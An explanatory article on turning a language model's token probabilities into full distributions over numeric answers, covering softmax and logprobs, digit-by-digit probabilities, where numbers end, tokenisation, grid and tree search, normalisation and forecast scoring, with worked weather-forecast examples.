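# Reading a full probability distribution from a language model's token probabilities

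## What is a distribution read from token probabilities?

A language model takes in text and computes the probability that each token (unit of text) in its vocabulary comes next. When a user asks for a number, the software ordinarily picks one continuation and shows only that number. But the model also computed probabilities for numbers the software didn't show, and anyone with access to those probabilities can collect them into a distribution over all the possible answers. This is called a logit readout, after the raw scores (logits) from which the probabilities are computed.

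People bet on questions with numeric answers, such as what tomorrow's high temperature in Chicago will be in whole degrees Fahrenheit. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) describes how the exchange Kalshi sells contracts on consecutive intervals such as 82–83°F, each paying one dollar if the high falls inside it. A price of 30 cents puts the probability of that interval at about 30 percent, and the prices together form a distribution for tomorrow's high. There are three ways to get a similar distribution from a language model.

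### Reading, sampling, asking

A logit readout prompts the model once with the question and an instruction to reply with only the number, then looks up the probabilities of "71", "72", "73" and so on at the start of the answer (a number that spans several tokens needs several look-ups). The 2026 paper *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* gets the probability of each candidate answer this way from one forward pass, which is one run of the network over the text.

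Sampling can estimate the distribution without access to token probabilities. The researcher asks the model the same question many times and counts the answers. If a value has true probability $p$, its observed frequency in $n$ samples has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 100 samples, the standard error for a value with 10 percent probability is 3 percentage points, and there is more than a one-in-three chance that a value with 1 percent probability never appears.

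One can also ask the model for a stated distribution, which it writes out in its reply, for example as a table of values and percentages or as a mean and a standard deviation. When there are many possible answers, this method takes by far the fewest queries. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compares the methods for a distribution over 300 airports: a readout takes 300 to 900 forward passes, sampling takes thousands of calls, and a stated distribution takes a single query.

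If the settings match, readout and sampling measure the same distribution, since each sample is a draw from the distribution that the readout computes. A stated distribution, which the model writes out as text, is a different object and can differ greatly from the other two. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models the exact bias of a coin and asked for a simulated flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the bias in the prompt, but the distributions that the models wrote out were much closer to it.

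Token probabilities give a distribution over which text comes next, which is not necessarily a distribution over events. A Kalshi weather contract, by contrast, pays according to the official weather report. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) illustrates the difference with a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Always predicting "heads" is right most often, so a model trained with rewards for correct predictions should put all its probability on "heads", and that 100 percent doesn't estimate anything about the coin. The example doesn't settle whether a readout can still count as what the model believes.

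### From logits to probabilities

The units of text are tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, a digit or a group of digits. For each token in the vocabulary the network outputs a logit, which can be any real number, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature. From here on, "temperature" means $T$, and "the high" means the high temperature in Chicago. Exponentiating makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1.

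Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a toy vocabulary of four words with logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At $T = 1$ the exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which sum to about 7.49, so the top word gets 3.32 / 7.49, or 0.44. Other temperatures leave the order of the words alone and change the gaps between them:

| Logit | $T=0.1$ | $T=0.5$ | $T=1$ | $T=10$ |
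|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

So the distribution depends on the temperature. $T = 1$ is the natural choice because it leaves the logits unchanged. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, a study of how models respond when asked for a random integer, Ansari (2026) treats the distribution at $T = 1$, with no tokens cut off, as the model's own. Ansari attributes any further change to the decoder, the software step that picks a token.

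Commercial interfaces that expose token probabilities usually return them as logprobs, which are their natural logarithms. A logprob of 0 means certainty, and more negative values mean less probable tokens. Exponentiating a logprob gives the probability. In an example from OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a model classifies a headline about a tennis champion's orchestra debut into one of four categories. The token "Art" has a logprob of −0.028, or a probability of 97.23 percent, and "Sports" has a logprob of −4.278, or 1.39 percent.

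Logprobs work as well as logits for a readout. At $T = 1$, a token's logprob is its logit minus $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. This term is the same for every token, so it cancels when logprobs replace logits in the softmax formula. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) relies on this to compute distributions over ratings from 0 to 5. The denominator sums over only the six digits, so the result is a distribution over the permitted ratings rather than the whole vocabulary.

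The software writes an answer one token at a time. It computes the distribution for the next token, picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is probable as the first token, and "Darwin" becomes probable once "Charles" has been appended. The software can pick greedily, always taking the most probable token, or randomly, in proportion to the probabilities. The probability of a longer string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it, so the string's logprob is the sum of its tokens' logprobs.

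Token probabilities depend heavily on whether a base model or an instruction-tuned model computes them. Developers train a base model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on requests paired with suitable responses, and usually also on ratings or rewards for its replies.

### Why a best guess is not enough

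Suppose a cold front will cross Chicago tomorrow and nobody can say whether it will arrive before the day warms up or after. This is a realistic kind of trouble. Crosier found that the betting market's lead over public forecasts was largest in Philadelphia, Chicago and New York in winter, when forecasters have to time the arrival of cold fronts. An invented but reasonable distribution for the high might look like this:

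| High (°F) | 47 | 48 | 49 | 65 | 66 | 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The mean is 58.8, which rounds to 59, a high that has probability zero in this distribution. Adding a standard deviation does not fix the problem, because the bell curve with the same mean and spread peaks at 58.8 and so makes 59 the most probable whole degree. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to the common practice of fitting one bell curve to an uncertain quantity in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*. They argue that a model which writes numbers digit by digit isn't restricted in this way and can put probability on 48 and on 66 while leaving out the values between. In *LLM Processes*, Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024) tested the idea by giving the model Llama-3-70B data from a process with two peaks,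 and obtained predictions with more than one peak.

The shape also matters to people who act on a forecast. According to Crosier, each degree of the daily high above 75°F adds roughly 340 to 480 megawatts to the evening peak in electricity demand in the Chicago utility zone. A firm forecast of 74 therefore implies no extra load. An even chance of 66 or 82 also has a mean of 74, but half the time the high is seven degrees over the threshold. The expected extra load is then roughly 1,200 to 1,700 megawatts, which can't be calculated from the mean alone.

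### Probability mass and probability density

The table of highs above is a discrete distribution. It gives each listed value a probability, also called its mass, and the masses add up to 1. Tokens always yield discrete distributions because each written number is a separate string. The true high temperature varies continuously, so it might be 66.2 or 66.37. A continuous quantity is usually described by a density, a curve whose *area* over an interval is the probability of that interval. The height of the curve at a single point is not a probability and can exceed 1.

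We convert mass to density by deciding which interval of real numbers a written number stands for (its bin) and dividing the mass by the bin's width. If "66" stands for everything from 65.5 to 66.5 and has mass 0.30, the density there is 0.30 per degree Fahrenheit. In Celsius the same bin is only 5/9 of a degree wide, so the density is 0.54 per degree, even though the forecast is the same. Densities are therefore comparable only between forecasts in the same units, which is easy to forget when a score depends on the logarithm of the density.

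### Measures of distance and accuracy

Some questions come with a whole distribution to compare against, such as the answers of a thousand survey respondents. Total variation distance suits these. For two discrete distributions $p$ and $q$,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$$

Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions match, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Ansari uses it to measure distance from a uniform distribution. For a random integer from 1 to 30, the distance was 0.135 for the base version of gemma-3-4b and 0.966 for the instruction-tuned version, out of a possible 0.967.

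Total variation takes no account of how far apart two numbers are. If someone shifts the whole cold-front forecast by 4 degrees, the old and new versions share no values and the distance is 1. If the shift is 40 degrees the distance is still 1. The Wasserstein distance repairs this. With $F_P(x)$ as the probability that $P$ gives to values up to and including $x$ (the cumulative distribution function),

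$$W_1(P,Q) = \int |F_P(x)-F_Q(x)|\,dx$$

It is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, so its values for the two shifts are 4 and 40. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural-science tasks for language models, uses it to compare models' distributions with those of human participants.

Tomorrow's high offers no distribution to compare against. There will be one outcome, $y$, and a score has to compare a distribution with a single number. The logarithmic score is

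$$S_{\log}(P,y) = -\log p(y)$$

or the surprise at the outcome. It depends only on the probability (or density) at $y$ itself, and it is infinite if the forecast ruled $y$ out. The continuous ranked probability score, CRPS, takes distance into account:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(P,y) = \int \big(F_P(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\big)^2dx$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}$ is 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. The score is an error in the units of the quantity, and for a forecast that names one value with certainty it equals the plain absolute error. Lower is better for both scores as written here, though some authors flip the sign. If the front comes late and the high is 66, three forecasts fare as follows:

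| Forecast | Log score | CRPS (°F) |
|---|---|---|
| The two-peaked distribution | 1.20 | 2.99 |
| Bell curve with the same mean and spread | 3.43 | 4.28 |
| 59 with certainty | infinite | 7.00 |

A forecast that put all its probability on 66 would have scored zero, the best possible, on both measures. On the day when the front came early and the high was 48, the same forecast would have had a CRPS of 18 and an infinite log score, so only averages over many questions are very informative.

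Both scores are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster who believes $Q$ can get the lowest expected penalty only by reporting $Q$ (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Exaggerating or hedging therefore raises the expected penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel also warn that two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data, so the choice of score must depend on how the forecast will be used.

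Calibration concerns a long run of forecasts. For single answers it means that, among all answers given with probability 0.7, about 70 percent turn out to be right. For a continuous quantity $Y$ with forecast $F$, the condition is

$$\Pr\big(F(Y)\le u\big)=u \quad\text{for every } u \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Outcomes fall below a calibrated forecast's 10 percent point a tenth of the time, below its median half the time, and so on. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) describes the usual check, which is to rank each outcome among samples from its forecast and see whether all ranks occur equally often. A calibrated forecast can still be too vague to be useful. For example, a forecaster who gives the historical spread of November highs as the forecast for every day in November can be perfectly calibrated, but the forecast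 won't help anyone decide whether to take a coat on a particular day. The log score and CRPS penalise this vagueness as well as miscalibration, so they can distinguish between two calibrated forecasts when one is sharper.

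## How do token probabilities become probabilities of whole numbers?

A model that writes numbers digit by digit doesn't compute a single probability for the number 18. It computes a probability for "1" and then, with "1" in place, a probability for "8". The chain rule of probability joins the two. If a number $s$ consists of the tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n$, then

$$P(s) = p(t_1)\,p(t_2\mid t_1)\cdots p(t_n\mid t_1,\dots,t_{n-1})\;p(\text{end}\mid t_1,\dots,t_n)$$

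Every factor also depends on the prompt. The last factor, which is easy to forget, is the probability that the number stops there (termination).

### A worked example

Suppose a model is asked for tomorrow's high in whole degrees Celsius, and each digit is one token. In this invented example, the model assigns the first token a probability of 0.50 for "1", 0.40 for "2", 0.06 for "9", and 0.04 for a word. After "1", it assigns 0.40 each to "8" and "9", and the remaining 0.20 to non-numeric tokens, such as letters, that make the answer invalid. After "2", it assigns 0.60 to "0" and 0.40 to "1". Once the number is 9, 18, 19, 20, or 21, the model ends the answer with probability 1.

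| Number | First token | Second token | End | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.06 | – | 1 | 0.06 |
| 18 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 19 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 21 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.16 |

The products add up to 0.86. The missing 0.14 is the probability of invalid answers. Answers that start with a word account for 0.04, and answers that start with "1" but then become invalid account for 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10. One has to decide how to handle this missing probability, for example whether to rescale the other probabilities so that they add up to 1.

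Software normally adds logprobs instead of multiplying probabilities, because products over long strings become too small for a computer to store accurately.

The most probable number is 20, but the most probable first token is "1". Greedy decoding picks "1" and can then produce only 18 or 19. So the answer at temperature 0 may not be the most probable number.

The example also shows that adjacent numbers can depend on different token probabilities. The numbers 18 and 19 share their first token, while 19 and 20 share no tokens. If the model moved 0.10 of probability from "1" to "2" at the first step, 18 and 19 would each lose 0.04, 20 would gain 0.06 and 21 would gain 0.04. A small change in the first token's probabilities therefore creates a step in the distribution between 19 and 20.

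The method goes back to *Numeracy for Language Models* (Spithourakis and Riedel, 2018). Language models of the time often had a fixed vocabulary of whole words and replaced any number outside it with an "unknown" symbol. This was a serious loss in the hospital records that Spithourakis and Riedel studied, where numbers were 4.3 percent of the running text but more than 40 percent of the distinct tokens. Their digit-level network computes a number's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its symbols, which come from a set of twelve: the ten digits, the decimal point and an end symbol. It can therefore give a probability to any number, including numbers that never occurred in its training data.

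Spithourakis and Riedel measured the models' performance as perplexity, the number of sides on a fair die that would be as hard to predict as the next number. With a correction for unknown numbers, perplexity on the hospital records was about 58,000 for the ordinary word-level model and 263 for the digit-level one. Using digits explains only part of the improvement, since a model that kept a vocabulary of whole numbers but handled it separately from words reached 496. When they plotted the digit-level model's probabilities against the values of the numbers, they got a sawtooth curve.

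Digits are ordinary tokens in the vocabulary of today's language models, so computing a number's probability doesn't require a special network. But the vocabulary has no token reserved for the end of a number, so whoever computes the probability has to decide what counts as an ending.

### Where a number ends

The numbers 1, 12 and 120 all start with "1", so the probability of writing "1" includes the probabilities of all three. This is the prefix problem. Suppose a model writes "12" with probability 0.15, then either stops with probability 0.80 or adds a "0" with probability 0.20, and always stops after "120". The number 12 has probability 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12, and 120 has probability 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03. Leaving out the probability of stopping gives 0.15 for 12 and 0.03 for 120, which counts 0.03 twice. Rescaling the results to add up to 1 doesn't fix this, because the result for 12 still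 includes probability that belongs to 120.

Requeima and colleagues point out this flaw in LLMTime, the forecasting method of Gruver and colleagues. The product of $p(1)$ and $p(2\mid 1)$ is supposed to be the probability of a value between 12 and 13, but it also covers 120 to 130, 1,200 to 1,300 and so on. Their cure is a terminal token, in practice a line break, after every value in the prompt. The model then sees a consistent pattern of numbers followed by line breaks, and the probability of 12 becomes

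$$p(1)\,p(2\mid 1)\,p(\text{line break}\mid 12)$$

A terminal token, such as a line break, distinguishes 12 from both 120 and 12.5. Requeima and colleagues note that the probability of "12" plus a line break may differ from the probability the model gives to the whole interval from 12 to 13. They compared their distributions by eye with histograms of 1,000 samples at each point and were satisfied with the match.

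Another cure is to accept any ending that isn't a digit:

$$P(s) = p(s)\,\Big(1-\sum_{d=0}^{9} p(d\mid s)\Big)$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability of writing the string $s$, whatever comes after it. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) used this correction to get a model's distribution over the integers from 0 to 100. The correction accepts more answers than requiring a terminal token does, because "12", "12." and "12 degrees" all count as 12. But 12.5 also counts as 12, because a decimal point isn't a digit, and so does 12,000 if the model writes it with a comma. If such answers are possible, the sum has to include those continuations too.

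The third cure is to write all numbers at the same width, with leading zeros: 001, 012, 120. No number is then the beginning of another, and the end comes after three digits by construction. The drawbacks are that one must know the largest possible answer in advance and that "012" is an unusual way to write twelve, so an untrained model may give it little probability. (Training a model on fixed-width numbers gets round the second drawback.)

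The choice of rule can matter very little. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) had 11 open models rate interviews on a depression questionnaire with a total score from 0 to 24. The intended rule multiplied the probability of each of the 25 totals by the probability that no digit follows. By mistake, the code did this only for totals whose tokens begin a longer candidate, as "1" begins "12" when every digit is a token. Lin recomputed 125 totals for each of four models under both rules, using the same forward passes so that only the rule differed. The expected total changed by at most 0.008 points, and no participant crossed the screening threshold of 10.

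This is probably because a model is unlikely to add a digit to "17" when the prompt gives 24 as the top of the scale. Both rules corrected the totals that could continue into another valid total, so the result doesn't show that termination can be ignored. Batching caused a larger error in the same study. When Lin reran the prompts in different batches, which slightly changes how the computer rounds, one expected total moved by 0.68 points and one of 500 screening decisions changed.

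### How tokenisers split numbers

Tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, don't all give each digit its own token. Those of LLaMA and LLaMA-2 do, but GPT-3's uses byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens out of characters that often occur together. It cuts 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and Gruver and colleagues warn that changing one digit can shift all the cuts. The chain rule still holds, with one factor per chunk, but each step has many more possible tokens, and they don't match fixed place values such as tens and hundreds.

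Small integers are easier to handle when the tokeniser groups digits into chunks. Belem and colleagues checked that the OpenAI models they used in 2024 had a single token for each integer from 0 to 100, so the probabilities at one position covered the whole scale. Because "1" and "12" are then separate tokens, the probability of "1" doesn't include that of "12". The prefix problem returns with longer numbers, for instance if the tokeniser writes 1000 as "100" and "0".

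LLMTime forces GPT-3 to work digit by digit by putting spaces between the digits and commas between the values. It also fixes the number of decimal places and then drops the decimal point, which saves tokens. With two decimal places, the series 0.123, 1.23, 12.3, 123.0 becomes

`1 2 , 1 2 3 , 1 2 3 0 , 1 2 3 0 0`

The encoding drops leading zeros, so "1 2 3" (1.23) is also the beginning of "1 2 3 0" (12.3), and the probability of 1.23 has to include the probability of the comma that ends it. Putting spaces between digits improved GPT-3's forecasts on a series of Australian wine sales but made LLaMA-2's worse. Gruver and colleagues explain that LLaMA-2 already uses one token per digit, so the spaces only make the text longer and less like its training data. An encoding that works for one model therefore needs to be tested again on any other.

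LLMTime rescales the data as well as dropping the decimal point. Requeima and colleagues argue that rescaling throws away information, since the size and format of a number are clues to what it measures. They left the values as they were and got more accurate forecasts of daily high temperatures in London than LLMTime did with the same model, Llama-2-7B. The two methods also differ in how they present the dates and handle missing days, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rescaling. In their own tests on series without any description, numbers scaled to roughly 0 to 1 gave better results than larger ones. The case for raw values is therefore stronger when the prompt includes a description of the numbers.

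Different tokens can also represent the same value. After "Answer:", a model may write "2" with or without a space in front, and many tokenisers have a different token for each. Lin adds up the probabilities of both variants before comparing answers. In Lin's example, one option has two variants with probability 0.25 each, and another has a single variant with probability 0.40. The first option is more probable, at 0.50, but greedy decoding would write the second.

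The same reasoning applies to "18" and "18.0", or "2000" and "2,000", if the instructions allow both. Before one adds the spellings together, the probability of each must include the probability that the number ends there. Otherwise the probability of "18" already includes that of "18.0", and the sum counts "18.0" twice. Spithourakis and Riedel avoided the issue by removing thousands separators and leading zeros from their data before training, so that "2,000" became "2000" and "007" became "7". This works when one trains the model oneself, but with somebody else's model one can only ask for a particular spelling and check how much probability the others get.

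### Expanding a tree of digits

There are two common ways to get from these rules to a full distribution. One treats the possible answers as a tree, with a branch for each next token:

1. Run the model on the prompt and read the probabilities of all possible next tokens.
2. Start a branch for each token that could begin an admissible number, and give the branch that token's probability.
3. Take the most probable unfinished branch, run the model on the prompt plus the digits so far, and multiply the branch's probability by the probability of each possible next token.
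4. If a continuation ends the number, record the number with its product. Keep the other numeric continuations as new, longer branches.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the unfinished branches together hold less than some small amount, such as 0.001.

The worked example takes eight runs of the model: one on the prompt, one each after "1" and "2", and one each after "9", "18", "19", "20" and "21" to confirm that the number ends there.

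The prefix property makes it safe to stop the search early, because the probability of a string is an upper limit on the combined probability of everything that begins with it. If "7" has probability 0.0004, then 7, 70 to 79, 700 to 799 and all other numbers that start with 7 have a combined probability of at most 0.0004, so the software can skip them with an error no larger than that.

The tree can also reveal unexpected answers. If the model sometimes replies in Fahrenheit, the mistake will show up as a branch at 64 or 66.

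### Scoring every candidate on a grid

The other way is to list all the answers in advance and compute a probability for each. A language model produces a next-token distribution at every position of a text it is given, so one forward pass over the prompt plus "18" and a line break yields all three factors for 18. The steps are:

1. Choose a range and a step, such as 0 to 40 in steps of 1.
2. Write out each candidate in the same format, followed by the terminal token.
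3. Run the model on the prompt once and store the network's intermediate results (the cache).
4. For each candidate, run the model on the candidate's own tokens, starting from the cache, and add up their logprobs.
5. Exponentiate the sums, then divide by their total if the grid should add up to 1.

*LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression* (Biggs and Willis, 2026) does this with the open model Qwen-3.6-27B. In one test, the model is given 20 weekly measurements of carbon dioxide at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii and predicts the level on 64 other dates. The allowed range is 405 to 430 parts per million in steps of 0.1, which makes 251 candidates for each date, or about 16,000 in total. Before forecasting, the model writes up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning about the series. A cache lets the computer process the data and the reasoning once instead of repeating that work for every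 candidate. After that, the computer only has to process a short query for each date and a handful of tokens per candidate.

Lin takes the sharing further with software that encodes each interview transcript once and then evaluates the different questions and answers together in a few forward passes. A mask inside the network lets each continuation draw only on the transcript and its own earlier tokens. For the prompts that Lin tested, the logprobs agreed with separate evaluation to within 0.0001 in 32-bit arithmetic. In a 16-bit format popular for its speed, the probabilities of answer options differed by up to 0.03, so differences of a percentage point or two between readouts may be due only to rounding.

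A grid covers only the listed answers, so it omits any answer outside the range or in another format. If the software divides by the total in step 5, the result no longer shows how much probability was omitted, so it's sensible to store the total before dividing.

### How many runs it takes

The number of runs depends on the range, the precision and whether the software checks the endings. The table below assumes one token per digit and no skipped branches. "Endings assumed" means the software doesn't check what follows a number when extending it couldn't give an allowed answer, as with 37 on a scale from 0 to 100.

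| Admissible answers | Candidates on a grid | Tree runs, endings assumed | Tree runs, all endings checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integers from 0 to 100 | 101 | 11 | 102 |
| 0.000 to 0.999, after a supplied "0." | 1,000 | 111 | 1,111 |
| 0.000 to 100.000 | 100,001 | 11,205 | 111,206 |

The 11 runs for integers are one on the prompt, one after each digit from 1 to 9, and one after "10" to separate 10 from 100. One run is enough if the tokeniser has a single token for each integer up to 100 and the interface shows all the tokens, again assuming that the number ends after that token.

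Belem and colleagues ran the model 101 times per prompt to score the integers from 0 to 100. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, 900 prompts took their graphics processors about nine days, so they used the method for only a few models. If the tokeniser really does split numbers into single digits, as they describe, the tree would have needed far fewer runs, because many of the strings begin with the same digits. In the carbon dioxide forecasts, all 251 candidates start with "4", and a digit tree needs only 58 runs to reach the last decimal of every one.

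Fewer runs don't always take less time, though. The candidates on a grid don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can evaluate hundreds at once. A tree that skips improbable branches needs the results from one level before it can choose which branches to follow at the next. For a hundred integers and a cached prompt, a grid is simpler and probably fast enough. At three decimal places over a wide range, a grid becomes impractical and the tree is the better choice. One can also start with a coarse grid and refine it only where most of the probability lies.

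### Why the answer needs a fixed format

All these calculations assume that the next token starts the number. If the prompt ends with a question, a chat model may well begin with "The", "Around" or "I" and give the number later. To get the probability of 18, one would then have to add up its probability over the huge number of possible wordings that could come before it.

The usual solution is to write the beginning of the model's answer for it. Lin's software starts the reply with "Score:", and Biggs and Willis start it with the date of the forecast and a comma. The model then has to write only a number and an ending. Even adding a space to the end of this prefix changes which tokens carry the probability, because after "Score:" the model still has to write the space itself.

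The prompt should also state the unit. A temperature of 18 °C is about 64 °F, so without a stated unit the distribution can have peaks near both numbers, which reflect uncertainty about the unit rather than the weather. Similarly, three million dollars could be written as 3, 3000 or 3000000, depending on whether the unit is millions, thousands or single dollars. Biggs and Willis include a list of constraints in each prompt, which contains the allowed range, the unit and an instruction to reply only with the date and the value.

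Precision needs the same care. If the earlier values in the prompt have one decimal place, the model will tend to continue "18" with a decimal point. A grid of whole numbers, each followed by a line break, would then give every candidate a tiny probability. Dividing by the total would hide this, and the result would describe only the rare cases in which the model breaks the pattern. Biggs and Willis use one setting for both purposes: the number of decimals in the observed data is also the step of the grid. (The precision also sets the width of each number's bin.)

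Punctuation can also make numbers ambiguous. Some countries write decimals with a comma, so "12,5" could be read as twelve and a half. Requeima and colleagues therefore separate the two values in each pair with a comma and a space. A minus sign comes before the digits, so the model has to predict the sign of the answer first. In their tests, wider ranges and negative values both tended to make predictions less accurate, which they attribute to the extra digits and the sign that the model has to get right. It's usually easier to read a distribution over positive numbers of moderate size, if the quantity can be expressed naturally that way.

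## What happens to invalid answers and to tokens the interface hides?

Probability can be lost between the model and the finished distribution because the model gives some of it to replies that aren't admissible numbers, and because a commercial interface may leave admissible numbers out of the list of tokens it returns. In the worked example with highs in Celsius, the admissible answers (9, 18, 19, 20 and 21) have a total probability of 0.86, which is called the valid mass. The treatment of the other 0.14 can change which number has the highest probability.

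### Rescaling once or at every step

Global normalisation divides the probability of every complete answer by the valid mass $V$:

$$P_{\text{global}}(s)=\frac{P(s)}{V},\qquad V=\sum_{s'}P(s')$$

At each token position, local normalisation discards the tokens that would make the answer invalid (masking) and rescales the probabilities of the others to add up to 1. In the example, the first step discards the word, which had probability 0.04, so "1" rises from 0.50 to 0.50 / 0.96 = 0.521. The next step discards the non-numeric tokens after "1", so "8" rises from 0.40 to 0.50. The number 18 therefore has a probability of 0.521 × 0.50, or 0.260.

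| Number | Before rescaling | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.06 | 0.070 | 0.063 |
| 18 | 0.20 | 0.233 | 0.260 |
| 19 | 0.20 | 0.233 | 0.260 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.279 | 0.250 |
| 21 | 0.16 | 0.186 | 0.167 |

Global normalisation makes 20 the most probable answer, while local normalisation makes 18 and 19 the most probable. The difference comes from the 0.10 of probability that the model assigns to invalid answers starting with "1". Local normalisation adds all of it to 18 and 19, because they are the only valid answers that start with "1". Global normalisation divides it among all five numbers in proportion to their probabilities.

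If $a_i$ is the total probability of the tokens allowed at step $i$, then

$$P_{\text{local}}(s)=\frac{P(s)}{a_1a_2\cdots a_n}$$

So local normalisation divides the probability of 18 by 0.96 × 0.80 = 0.768 and that of 20 by only 0.96, while global normalisation divides both by 0.86. The two methods agree if the local divisor is the same for every answer. This is always true when each answer is a single token and the ending is certain, because probability can then be lost at only one step.

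The gap can be much larger than in the example. Suppose the permitted range is 0 to 30, but the model also puts probability on 35. It writes "3" with probability 0.30, and then "5" with probability 0.95 or "0" with probability 0.05. The remaining 0.70 goes to valid numbers from 10 to 29. The valid mass is 0.715, and global normalisation gives 30 a probability of 0.015 / 0.715, or 2 percent. With local normalisation, "0" is the only token left after "3", so the answer 30 gets the full probability of "3", which is 30 percent. Anyone who saw only the locally normalised result would think the model strongly favoured the top of the scale.

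Global normalisation gives the probability of each number, conditional on the reply being valid. It preserves the ratios between answers, so 20 remains 1.2 times as probable as 18. Local normalisation gives the distribution that users will get from software that blocks invalid tokens while the model writes, which is known as constrained decoding. Global normalisation is better for finding out what the model itself computes, because masking makes the model continue with a valid token where it would usually have produced an invalid one.

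The drawback of global normalisation is its cost. Masking needs only the probabilities at the current step, but $V$ is a sum over all admissible answers. Shysheya, Bronskill and colleagues (2025), in *JoLT*, present a method for predicting entries in data tables, and they use the global formula when the entry is one of a few categories. For numbers they consider it impractical because it would take too many calls to the model. They prefer to draw samples and throw away any that don't parse as a number. This is global normalisation by other means: the samples that survive come from exactly the distribution $P(s)/V$. (A digit tree makes the direct calculation cheaper.)

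Constrained decoding is also common in forecasting. According to Biggs and Willis, Williams and colleagues' Direct Prompt method uses it and improves significantly on the earlier results of Requeima and colleagues. The mask guarantees a well-formed number but not a sensible one, and Williams and colleagues still found predictions that were off by more than 500 percent.

Some researchers avoid choosing between local and global normalisation. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* uses single-digit ratings from 0 to 5, so both methods divide by the total probability of the six digits. Belem and colleagues build distributions over the integers from 0 to 100 and put the probability of every other reply in an extra bin instead of rescaling.

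### What a low valid mass means

Rescaling hides the valid mass (the total probability of valid answers), so one has to check it beforehand. If it is only 0.02, the rescaled distribution describes only the 2% of replies in which the model gave a valid answer.

Formatting is usually why a model gives probability to invalid answers. Belem and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave less probability to numbers when "Given", "The" or "And" was a likely first word, which suggests that the model was about to write a sentence. Their small open models, OLMo (7B) and Gemma (2B), were so sensitive to formatting that they often gave negligible probability to all integers from 0 to 100 combined. They had also tried Llama-2 and a larger Gemma, and found that even white space in the prompt mattered. Freedman and Toni (2025) had the same problem in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate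 Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*. They asked for only a percentage, but the likely next tokens from their small open models included non-numeric ones, so they gave up on reading token probabilities from those models.

A low valid mass can also mean that the model would decline to answer. The moral questionnaire study ran its questions by sampling as well as by readout. When sampled, models in a few cases still refused to give a rating after repeated attempts, and the researchers dropped the persona concerned from that model's results. The readout almost entirely removes such failures, which the researchers count as an advantage, but rescaling the small probabilities of the six rating digits doesn't turn a refusal into an opinion. If "I" has probability 0.97 and the six digits share 0.01, the accurate result is that the model doesn't give a rating.

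Invalid answers can also come from a wrong unit, a number outside the range, or extra decimal places. The tokens that hold the invalid probability usually show which of these happened, and the prompt can then be fixed. If the valid mass remains low, comparisons between prompts need care. Suppose the valid mass is 0.95 for one wording of a question and 0.40 for another. A difference between the two rescaled distributions may then have little to do with which numbers the model favours, because the second wording may lead the model to write full sentences in cases where it would otherwise have given a high number.

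### How far a truncated list can be off

Someone running an open model on their own computer can see all these probabilities, but a commercial interface typically returns only a top-k list, the $k$ most probable tokens at each position. The coverage, $c$, is the valid mass in this list, and $h$ is the valid mass hidden by the interface, so the total valid mass is $c+h$.

The obvious thing to do is to rescale the visible answers to add up to 1. The error this causes is easy to work out. A visible answer with probability $m$ should get $m/(c+h)$ after global normalisation, but gets $m/c$, which is larger. The hidden answers should get $h/(c+h)$ between them and get nothing. So the share of probability in the wrong place, which is the total variation distance, is

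$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac{h}{c+h}$$

In practice we know only an upper limit on $h$. The fraction grows with $h$, so substituting that limit for $h$ gives the largest possible error.

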